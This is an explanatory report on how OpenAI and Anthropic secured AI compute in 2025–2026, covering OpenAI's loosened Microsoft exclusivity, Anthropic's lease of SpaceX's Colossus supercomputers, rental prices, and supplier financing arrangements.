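On October 28, 2025, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose, and rewrote its agreement with Microsoft. In effect, Microsoft exchanged its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future compute orders for a contract in which OpenAI agreed to buy "an incremental $250B of Azure services" (OpenAI, 2025).

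The statement gave no period or capacity for the $250 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to pay $13 million to $16 million per megawatt per year elsewhere. At that price, $250 billion would rent 2.6 to 3.2 gigawatts for six years. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts from all its suppliers combined at the end of 2025.

The new terms also let OpenAI serve products other than the API from any cloud, while the API had to stay on Azure until OpenAI reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Very fast AI progress could therefore have changed the contract without renegotiation, because a verified declaration would have ended the requirement to keep the API on Azure and, eventually, OpenAI's revenue-share payments.

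Six days later, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services and would start using the capacity immediately, The Information reported. A contract of that size takes longer than six days to negotiate, so OpenAI presumably knew that the right of first refusal was about to end, and may have pushed to end it partly so that it could sign.

### Any cloud, for any product

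OpenAI announced a wider partnership with Amazon on February 27, 2026, and the two companies raised their contract by $100 billion. On the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the model answers each request without stored memory of earlier ones. According to OpenAI (2026), this included stateless calls that came out of its work with Amazon, and OpenAI's own products would also run on Azure. OpenAI could still commit to compute elsewhere.

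This arrangement split OpenAI's compute in two. OpenAI could rent as many chips from Amazon as it liked, but it could not run its ordinary API traffic on them. If API demand jumped, OpenAI needed more Azure capacity, even if its chips at Amazon were idle.

The restriction ended two months later, on April 27, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve all its products from any cloud provider. New products would still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, became non-exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and would no longer depend on its progress toward AGI.

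In 2024 OpenAI could send inference to Oracle, with Microsoft's agreement, but frontier pre-training stayed on the machines it had built with Microsoft. After January 2025, research and training were the main work it could place with other suppliers. Products other than the API followed in October, and the API came last. The remaining limits in 2025 and early 2026 would therefore have mattered more to OpenAI's sales than to a race to build better models.

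### The suppliers and their promises

The table lists the contracts with known terms. A dash marks a term that the available accounts do not give.

| Supplier | Signed or announced | Capacity | Term | Value | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025 | – | – | $250bn on top of earlier commitments | Stated by the companies |
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | – | To October 2030 | Up to $11.9bn | Ceiling, stated by CoreWeave |
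| CoreWeave | May 2025 | – | To 2029 | Up to $4bn | Ceiling, stated by CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | – | – | Up to $6.5bn | Ceiling, stated by CoreWeave |
| Google | May 2025 | – | – | – | Deal known from unnamed sources |
| Oracle | 2025 | 4.5 GW from 2027 | About five years | About $300bn | Press reports |
| Amazon | November 2025 | – | Seven years | $38bn | Announced contract value |
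| Amazon | February 2026 | – | – | $100bn more | Announced contract value |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 MW | In stages through 2028 | Over $10bn | Capacity announced, value from press reports |

In 2023 OpenAI rented compute from a single cloud. It now rents from other providers too, and its contract with Cerebras, which makes very large chips for fast inference, adds quite different hardware.

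CoreWeave (2025) put its three contracts with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion together. In a filing quoted in *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki, CoreWeave told investors that OpenAI "has committed to pay us up to approximately $11.9 billion". OpenAI's minimum could be lower, because some of the money may depend on CoreWeave delivering. According to Ludlow (2025), in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*, Bloomberg had reported that the first contract also gave OpenAI a sizeable stake in CoreWeave.

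When a contract specifies a price and a term but not a capacity, the same rates give a rough estimate of its size. Amazon's first $38 billion would rent about 340 to 420 megawatts for seven years. CoreWeave's $22.4 billion, spread over five years, would rent at most 280 to 340 megawatts. Both are much smaller than the Oracle contract, which is for more than twice the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

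The values add up to about $720 billion, which includes firm purchases, upper limits and press estimates. Oracle accounts for around 42%, Microsoft for 35% and Amazon for 19%. Microsoft's real share is higher, because the $250 billion leaves out what OpenAI had already agreed to buy.

OpenAI's deals with AMD and Nvidia should be left out of the sum, because those companies make chips that somebody else has to house and power. OpenAI, advised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, has a partnership with AMD for six gigawatts of its chips. In September 2025 OpenAI also signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least ten gigawatts of its systems, in the same week that Stargate's planned capacity reached about seven gigawatts, according to Converge Digest (2025). A rack of Nvidia chips in an Oracle building could count toward both Nvidia's ten gigawatts and Stargate's seven, so adding up the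 headline figures would credit OpenAI with far more compute than its suppliers plan to build. The Nvidia agreement is also only a letter of intent, and Microsoft easily dropped the same kind of agreement at Nscale's campus.

### Chips with two landlords

When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave to serve OpenAI, two contracts cover the same chips. CoreWeave owns and runs the machines. Microsoft pays CoreWeave and resells the capacity as part of Azure. Under this arrangement, OpenAI decides what the chips compute but has no contract with CoreWeave.

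Suppose CoreWeave rents 10,000 chips to Microsoft for $200 million a year, and Microsoft supplies them to OpenAI for $230 million a year, both for five years. CoreWeave reports $1 billion of future sales and Microsoft reports $1.15 billion. Together their backlogs, the contracts they have signed but not yet delivered, come to $2.15 billion, although OpenAI, the only company using the chips, will pay $1.15 billion. Adding up suppliers' backlogs to measure the AI build-out therefore counts such chips twice. The chips themselves can also be counted more than once, since they are part of CoreWeave's fleet, Azure's capacity and OpenAI's compute. In the pooled share they count once, for OpenAI.

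The chain also divides the risk. If OpenAI stops buying, Microsoft still owes CoreWeave, but it can use the chips for its own researchers or rent them to another customer. If CoreWeave fails, OpenAI can seek a remedy only from Microsoft. If Microsoft's lease ends before its contract with OpenAI does, Microsoft has to find other chips or persuade CoreWeave to renew. Unless the contracts name particular machines, OpenAI is entitled to an amount of computing, and Microsoft can change where it comes from.

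At least one more of these chains formed after OpenAI became free to rent from anyone. In June 2025 CoreWeave was due to provide capacity to Google's cloud, which would sell it on to OpenAI, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI already had two contracts with CoreWeave by then, so exclusivity cannot explain why it went through Google. A likelier reason is credit, since CoreWeave had named its OpenAI contract as an example of the risk of selling to private companies that might not pay, and Google is a much safer debtor. A lab can thus get chips through a large cloud company when their owner would hesitate to rent to it directly.

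### How much exclusivity held OpenAI back

The timing supports the view that exclusivity limited OpenAI's choice of suppliers. OpenAI had no known direct contract with another cloud company while Microsoft was its exclusive supplier. It signed with CoreWeave about two months after the January 2025 change and with Amazon within a week of the October change.

OpenAI's actual capacity is weaker evidence. It roughly tripled in 2024, the last full year of exclusivity, and again in 2025, so growth did not visibly speed up when the terms loosened. One reason is that the new contracts had delivered little by then, with Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts due only from 2027. Another is that Microsoft had been quite good at finding chips for OpenAI.

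Exclusivity would probably have limited OpenAI much more later on. To replace the other suppliers in the table, Microsoft would have had to take on about $470 billion of contracts beyond its own $250 billion. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), so the extra contracts equal about three and a half years of Azure's revenue at that rate. Microsoft could perhaps have raised the money, but it would have tied a huge part of its business to one customer. Spreading its orders let OpenAI divide that risk among several companies and draw on land, power and chip deliveries that no single owner had.

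Growth in demand may also explain both why OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their contract and why OpenAI turned to other suppliers. OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft wanted to provide, so on this reading exclusivity ended because it had started to constrain OpenAI. Pooling compute across many owners still requires a lab to be free to sign with them, but OpenAI's freedom to do so looks less like an accident of how the contract was written. A lab that grows fast enough can bargain its way out of an exclusive contract if its supplier also profits from its growth.

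OpenAI kept renting from Microsoft as it added other suppliers. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, against $24.1 billion in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Part of this was rent for Azure and part was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, but Microsoft did not disclose the split. According to the February statement, the revenue share also covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds, and Microsoft still owned 24% of OpenAI. Microsoft could therefore earn money from OpenAI's work on Amazon's chips, which must have made exclusivity easier to give up.

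The October 2025 terms also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has verified AGI, its models are subject to compute thresholds, which the companies described as far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest compute supplier, therefore has more reason than in 2023 to keep its chips for itself.

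## How Anthropic came to rent a competitor's supercomputers

Microsoft built supercomputers with OpenAI for OpenAI to use, but in May 2026 Anthropic rented one that a rival lab had built for itself, because it needed the machines to run Claude. The lab was xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, which built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok, a chatbot that competes with Claude. Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. Relations with Anthropic were poor, and that month Musk wrote on X that Claude was biased against several groups and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

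### What Anthropic rented

Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would use all of Colossus 1, which had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The chips were a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, and SpaceX moved its own training to a second site, Colossus II, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, then said the company would also take GB200 chips at Colossus II during June. SpaceX put the total at about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites in its final share-sale prospectus, dated June 12.

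If the chips at Colossus II draw as much power as those at Colossus 1, Anthropic had rented about 440 megawatts. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts SpaceX's compute early in the year at roughly a gigawatt, so SpaceX had leased out more than two-fifths of its capacity. SpaceX's own pooled share fell when Anthropic's rose, as Lab B's did in the worked example.

Anthropic wanted the chips mainly to run inference for Claude's subscribers. A passage of SpaceX's prospectus, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that SpaceX kept its most important training run, for Grok 5, at Colossus II. The lease could still help Anthropic's research indirectly, because each chip that serves customers in Memphis can free one elsewhere for research.

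### How the terms grew

SpaceX published the first terms in May, and Anthropic published a much larger version in October. The table combines Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) with two later accounts, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) and Infobae (2026). A dash marks a term the accounts do not give.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Monthly payment | Total | When either side can leave |
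|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's first prospectus | $1.25bn | Nearly $45bn, to May 2029 | At 90 days' notice |
| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25bn | About $44–46bn, to May 2029 | At 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| September | Anthropic's draft prospectus | – | Up to $84.5bn | – |
| October 26 | Anthropic's public prospectus | About $3.1bn at full delivery | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | At 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

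Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic expects the last of the capacity in December 2026 and pays different fees until then. It amended its prospectus again on November 10 without changing these terms.

SpaceX's accounts fit the larger figures, though SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since June. Its third-quarter report attributed 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". According to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic on October 29, citing a person familiar with the matter. Customer B's share works out to about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October rates, as one would expect if SpaceX was still delivering the extra chips.

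The $120.5 billion is a ceiling. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that payments at the stated rates would reach it between late July and early December 2029. Either the agreements now run past their original end in May 2029, or the ceiling includes money that Anthropic doesn't expect to spend.

### The earliest exit

Reports differ on when the agreements could first end. Cape Fear Advisors put the earliest exits at early April 2027 for the first agreement and the end of May for the second, while Infobae put them at late April and late June. Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with both because it gives only months, with "initial non-cancelable periods ending in January 2027 and March 2027", after which either side can give 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors seems to have counted from the first day of each month and Infobae from the last. The earliest end date is therefore between April 1 and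 May 1 for the first agreement and between May 30 and June 29 for the second.

Musk's account of the original terms suggests that a party cannot end the agreement on the last day of the initial period by giving notice before then. He called the deal a 180-day lease, which is the first three months plus 90 days' notice, and the October terms have the same structure.

Given those dates, Anthropic is committed to paying only a small part of the $120.5 billion ceiling. If both agreements ended as early as possible, it would pay the full $3.1 billion monthly fee for at least four months from December, or about $12 billion (10% of the ceiling). If they ended on the latest of these dates, it would pay for at most seven months, or about $22 billion (18%). The range is wide partly because the prospectus does not divide the monthly fee between the two agreements.

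The amendments made the deal much bigger but barely changed how far ahead Anthropic could count on the chips. When it announced the lease in May, it had them for six months, until about early November. When it filed its prospectus in late October, it had them for another five to eight months. Its contract with Google, by comparison, runs to 2033.

A court could also interrupt the supply. In July a lawsuit sought to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus II because SpaceX was allegedly running them without the required permits, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. The suit does not seem to have stopped the expansion, since Anthropic's amended prospectus in November still projected full delivery in December.

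### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

In its prospectus, SpaceX described the lease as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" that it could take back for its own projects if needed, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). It also assured investors, "We have sufficient capacity to provide compute for our own AI models" (*SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*).

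The New York Times reported that Colossus used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). Bloomberg found that Colossus 1 in particular was hard to use because SpaceX had run into delays in connecting it to its other data centers and mismatches between their chips (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

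Both problems matter much more for training than for inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step of one calculation, so a slow connection or chip delays the whole run. Answering a customer's request takes only a small group of chips in one place, and neighboring groups can use a different type of chip. Colossus 1 may therefore have been worth more to Anthropic, which had customers waiting, than to SpaceX, which wanted to train Grok.

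SpaceX also needed the money. Its AI business lost more than $6 billion in 2025, four times as much as the year before, because of cloud costs and the falling value of its GPUs. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. An idle chip loses value about as fast as a busy one, so almost any rent was better than none. By the third quarter the division was profitable, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). Its revenue that quarter was $7.6 billion, according to WAM's *SpaceX reported Q3 2026 total revenue of $14.6 bn* (2026), and Customer B's payments equal about two-thirds of that.

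The claim to have enough compute for Grok is harder to check. It was plausible in May, when SpaceX was leasing out about as much capacity as it had recently left idle. But by August, Musk had temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and warned that employees who wasted GPUs could lose their jobs immediately, the New York Times reported. He also told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark results. Once SpaceX could rent out any chip it owned, using chips for a Grok experiment meant giving up the rent it could have earned on them.

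SpaceX then cut back some of its own AI products. It ended its AI companions project in September and disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in November. The reports do not show that a chip shortage caused the cuts. SpaceX moved other engineers to work on Grok's core abilities, so it may have been concentrating its efforts.

### What Anthropic paid for a short lease

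Anthropic paid a lot for these chips. At the June terms it paid about $5.30 per GPU per hour:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

Its contract with Nscale works out to about $5.80 per hour for each of Nvidia's much newer Vera Rubin chips. Measured by power, the SpaceX lease cost about $34 million per megawatt-year, roughly twice the Nscale price. The $34 million figure depends on the estimate of 440 megawatts, but if the chips at Colossus II drew 50% more power than those at Colossus 1, the price would still be about $29 million.

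Some of the difference is presumably the premium Anthropic told investors it pays for short-term compute. The chips were also already installed and running, and Anthropic had customers to serve that month. Nscale still had to finish the building and power plant for its first tranche.

Rents this high quickly repay SpaceX's spending on new data centers. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that a gigawatt costs around $30 to 50 billion to build, so rent of $34 billion a year would match the building cost in 11 to 18 months. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told investors in October that new compute was paying for itself in "less than a year" at current prices, according to IBTimes UK. At the rents labs seem to pay on long contracts, it would take two to four years.

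A high price that lasts only six months does not protect the owner. Anthropic could leave just as prices fell, and SpaceX would then have to find another tenant or use the chips itself. SpaceX accepted that risk and, by Musk's account, asked for the terms that created it.

### Musk on taking the chips back

On May 28 Musk described the arrangement on X as a 180-day lease and added, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." He said SpaceX wanted to be able to take the capacity back if its own demand grew.

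SpaceX made a similar case to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, a few days later. SEC staff had asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing the Anthropic agreements with its prospectus, as companies must do with contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied on June 1 that it did not depend on them. Either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice, and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models, according to the letter as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

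SpaceX had a reason to stress how easily it could end the lease, because that argument kept the contracts private. It also had a reason to be accurate, because it was writing to its regulator just before a share sale. A few months later the argument looked weaker, because one customer was providing more than a third of the company's revenue and had secured a longer initial period. If SpaceX took the chips back now, it would have to replace rent that will reach about $37 billion a year once Anthropic's capacity is fully delivered.

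On November 11 someone posted on X a supposed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, which said that the SpaceX contract would not run beyond the middle of 2027. Infobae reported that neither company had confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later, at a New York Times conference, he said that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts, which is as much as SpaceX plans to build in all of 2027. The companies had not signed a contract for that additional capacity.

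Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. This says little about what either company intends, because neither can give notice before January 2027.

The rumor is at least consistent with the contract. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, the second would end in late May or June 2027. Anthropic would also have a reason to leave, because more Broadcom equipment is arriving in 2027 under long leases it can't cancel, and it could use those chips to replace some of the expensive short-term compute. Anthropic may therefore be as likely to end the lease as Musk is. His prediction that it will stay is also somewhat less credible because SpaceX's share price depends on investors believing that rents will continue.

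### From idle machines to a rental business

The lease gave the lab with more paying demand use of the chips. In the first quarter of 2026, just before the lease, Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion, nearly six times that of SpaceX's AI division, according to Verdict (2026). Every extra chip let Anthropic serve customers it would otherwise have limited or turned away, while SpaceX had more chips than Grok's users needed. Both companies could see this without a government's help, and Musk's dislike of Anthropic didn't prevent the deal. The first chips were available within weeks, much sooner than a new data center could have supplied them.

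The first lease is weaker evidence about a close race between labs. SpaceX gave up older machines that it had struggled to use, and it kept the site where it was training its next model. It was also behind Anthropic, and a lab loses less by renting to a competitor that is already ahead than to one at the same level. In November Mike Nicolls, who runs SpaceX's AI division, told employees that the company was falling behind Anthropic.

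The later agreements are more informative, because SpaceX could not have been renting out idle capacity when it raised the monthly fee to $3.1 billion. At June's price per megawatt, that fee would rent about 1.1 gigawatts, more than SpaceX's entire capacity at the start of the year. Prices have risen since, so the capacity rented is probably somewhat smaller. SpaceX expects to have around 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, and spent $19.6 billion on equipment and construction in the third quarter alone, mostly for AI. Much of the new capacity is going to tenants almost as soon as SpaceX installs it.

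Google, one of them, agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 if SpaceX delivered 110,000 GPUs by the end of September. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Google could leave or take fewer chips if SpaceX was late, and that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after December 31. The price works out to more than $11 per GPU per hour, over twice Anthropic's June price. The two contracts were made within a month of each other, so newer chips are a more likely explanation than a rise in the market price. The New York Times put Google's payments at around $800 million a month, which could mean that Google took fewer chips than planned.

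Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, wrote that rent from the two companies made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue. The third-quarter accounts do not quite support this, because the whole AI division brought in 52% of revenue, including sales of SpaceX's own AI products. By December, though, the share would be close to half, with the two contracts worth about $4 billion of the roughly $8.3 billion in monthly revenue that SpaceX expects.

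SpaceX probably still keeps more than half of its compute. Anthropic's 1.1 gigawatts would be a little over a third of the 3 gigawatts expected at the end of the year, and Google's chips perhaps another tenth. This supports SpaceX's claim that Grok has enough compute, unless other tenants take much of the rest.

Anthropic's dependence is at least as great. It expected to have just over 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, so SpaceX may be supplying up to 30% of its compute. If SpaceX gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace each part, and the two deadlines would fall about two months apart. It would have to find replacements in a market where, as SpaceX told its regulator, other customers would readily take the same chips.

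## Why suppliers commit their chips to the leading labs

SpaceX could probably have found other tenants for its chips, as it told its regulator, but it might not have found another that would pay $3 billion a month. Most chip owners with capacity to rent in 2026 faced a similar choice. The largest contracts went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which offered the most money and could persuade owners and lenders that they would pay.

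### How an owner chooses a tenant

Suppose two labs want the same chips for five years. Lab X offers $4.00 per chip-hour, and the owner thinks it has a 95% chance of paying to the end. Lab Y offers $4.50, but the owner puts its chance at 75%. If a lab fails, the owner can rent the chips to someone else for $2.00. For simplicity, any failure happens on the first day.

Lab X: 0.95 × $4.00 + 0.05 × $2.00 = $3.90

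Lab Y: 0.75 × $4.50 + 0.25 × $2.00 ≈ $3.88

The owner narrowly prefers Lab X, although Lab Y offers 50 cents more. If a company with excellent credit guaranteed Lab Y's rent, Lab Y's offer would be worth $4.50 and it would get the chips. A lab's credit matters more when the chips would be hard to rent out again. If the owner could re-rent them for only $1.00, Lab X's offer would be worth $3.85 and Lab Y's $3.63. Google's TPUs are closer to this case.

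Many owners borrow to buy the chips, so their lenders also need to be confident that the tenant will pay. Lenders tend to be more cautious than owners because they don't earn more when rents are high. An owner that can't borrow enough can ask the tenant to pay in advance. Oracle's backlog grew by $26 billion in one quarter of 2026, and ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* reported that the vast majority of its contracts involved prepayment, customers supplying their own hardware, or similar terms.

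### What a lab can afford to offer

A lab's revenue per dollar spent on compute shows how much of the rent its customers cover. Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's figure at $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the earlier quarter, investors had to pay for most of the compute as well as the staff, but by the later one, rents could have doubled and Anthropic's sales would still have covered its compute.

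Part of this increase came from Anthropic underestimating demand. It had ordered its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so its compute bill stayed the same when more customers arrived than it had planned for. A high ratio can therefore be a sign that a lab has too few chips. With more chips, Anthropic might have earned less per dollar but more in total.

The third quarter fits this reading. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026), while compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026). Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70. Compute spending grew by around $4.4 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with only about $1.20 of extra revenue. Other costs rose too, and an operating profit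 of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also noted the slower growth.

Anthropic blamed its $567 million Q3 operating loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customer B, apparently Anthropic, paid SpaceX about the same amount that quarter, so nearly all of this compute probably came from SpaceX.

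Anthropic could still justify the purchase. In the first half of the year, it earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers, because most of its compute went to research. When customers are waiting, an extra chip serving them can earn several times its rent, even after reseller fees, so few other tenants could match Anthropic's bid.

Investors' money lets a lab offer suppliers more than its sales would support. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October, according to thezvi. It then went public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, which would have raised at most $74 billion, including the extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy. The offering raised $81 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan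 Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), so investors bid more than Anthropic had expected.

Anthropic's reported net losses are a poor measure of its ability to pay its suppliers. Of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss for Anthropic.

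### Rental prices and scarcity

Rents for AI chips rose sharply in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found from Ornn Data prices that renting Nvidia's H200 cost 160% more in October than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents rose 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost slightly more to rent, although chips normally lose value every year.

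iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reported increases of 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100 from the same data. These numbers seem to measure something else, namely how far rents stood above the level they would have reached if each chip had lost its value evenly over six years.

Rents rose unevenly. Most fell in the first quarter, with H100 and B200 rents dropping about 23%, and began to recover in April and May. H200 rents jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, then climbed again into October. The weak first quarter suggests that chips were not especially scarce at the start of the year. Consistent figures for 2025 are harder to find, partly because the market is young. S&P Global Energy, which assesses oil, gas and power prices, only started publishing daily GPU prices late in 2026. It said that differences between chips, providers and contract terms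 made the cost of comparable capacity hard to judge.

Estimates of rental prices depend heavily on the method. In mid-October an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised rate was 29% higher, a difference nearly as large as the H100's price increase over the whole year.

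For newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 on November 28. The B300 price is close to the roughly $11 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Anthropic's six-year contract with Nscale works out to only about $5.80 for the still newer Vera Rubin chips. The shortage is therefore mostly of chips available now, and Anthropic and Nscale probably expected rents to fall.

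Ornn's data can't show whether the increase came from more demand for AI services, late chip deliveries, a lack of powered buildings or something else. Price indexes also mostly cover the capacity left after the labs and large companies have signed long contracts. This remainder is small, so a modest rise in demand can move its price a lot. Smaller companies and universities that rent by the hour pay the higher price without a lab's revenue, and some of them will rent fewer chips.

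### Suppliers that help pay the rent

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. The table shows the main arrangements.

| Supplier | Form of support | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Convertible notes, 2023 to 2025 | $8bn | Already invested |
| Amazon | Later investment | $5bn at once, up to $20bn more | Commercial milestones for the later part |
| Google | Further funding | $30bn | Google can tie it to revenue targets |
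| Broadcom | Convertible notes that cover chip rent | Up to $42bn | Eligible quarterly lease payments |
| Broadcom | Guarantee for an earlier leasing company | $29bn | Anthropic fails to pay |
| Broadcom | Guarantee for the $63bn leasing company | Up to about $43bn | Anthropic fails to pay and the chips sell for too little |

The terms of Amazon's later funding are unclear. Augment linked it to commercial milestones, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites Amazon's quarterly report, which describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers compute, along with an option to invest up to $5 billion more. These may be parts of the same package. If so, Amazon provides some of the money as it delivers the chips that the money will help pay for.

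Anthropic can make its quarterly chip lease payments by giving Broadcom notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026).

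With annual compounding, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.54 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.84 billion at 13%. With the 15% discount, Broadcom could exchange the larger debt for shares worth almost $2.2 billion. The credit therefore gets much more expensive when Anthropic's sales disappoint, although it still lets Anthropic keep the chips without paying cash.

Broadcom's guarantee for the $63 billion leasing company protects the lenders if Anthropic stops paying. If the equipment then sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. With $50 billion outstanding, for example, the lenders are guaranteed to recover at least $36.25 billion. If the equipment sells for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $16.25 billion and the lenders lose $13.75 billion. If it sells for $40 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $10 billion.

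Broadcom guaranteed about $29 billion of the earlier leasing company's $35 billion debt. Apollo, an investment firm, sponsors that company and takes the first losses, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic through the guarantee and the notes together could be up to $114 billion. It would probably never reach that total, because each rent payment Anthropic makes with a note should also reduce the amount Broadcom guarantees.

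Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements, despite the risk, to compete with Nvidia, which also helps some large customers finance their chips. A supplier that owns part of a lab also gains when its chips make the lab more valuable. Amazon, for example, has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%. If it held that much, and a chip earned $1 in rent while adding $2 to Anthropic's value, Amazon would gain $1.24, compared with $1 from a tenant it had no stake in at the same rent.

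Suppliers get very little control in exchange for their chips. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes, while a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon can profit from Anthropic's success, but its shares don't let it choose what Anthropic computes.

### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics object that this financing is circular. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has spent anything. Both companies look more successful, so investors value them more highly and they can raise money for a larger round. Broadcom's notes come close to this, since Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent for chips that Broadcom sold to the leasing company.

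OpenAI receives financial backing from its chip suppliers and also provides it. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in early 2026, well below the $100 billion it had considered. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as deliveries reach certain milestones, though no deliveries had reached one by the end of September. OpenAI also lent $1 billion to Cerebras, one of its suppliers, according to the German investor site AktienCheck in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026).

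Outside customers already pay Anthropic more than it spends on compute. In the first nine months of 2026, it had $33.2 billion of revenue against roughly $19 billion of compute and infrastructure costs. It also still holds most of the money it has raised, so those funds can't have paid for much of its compute so far.

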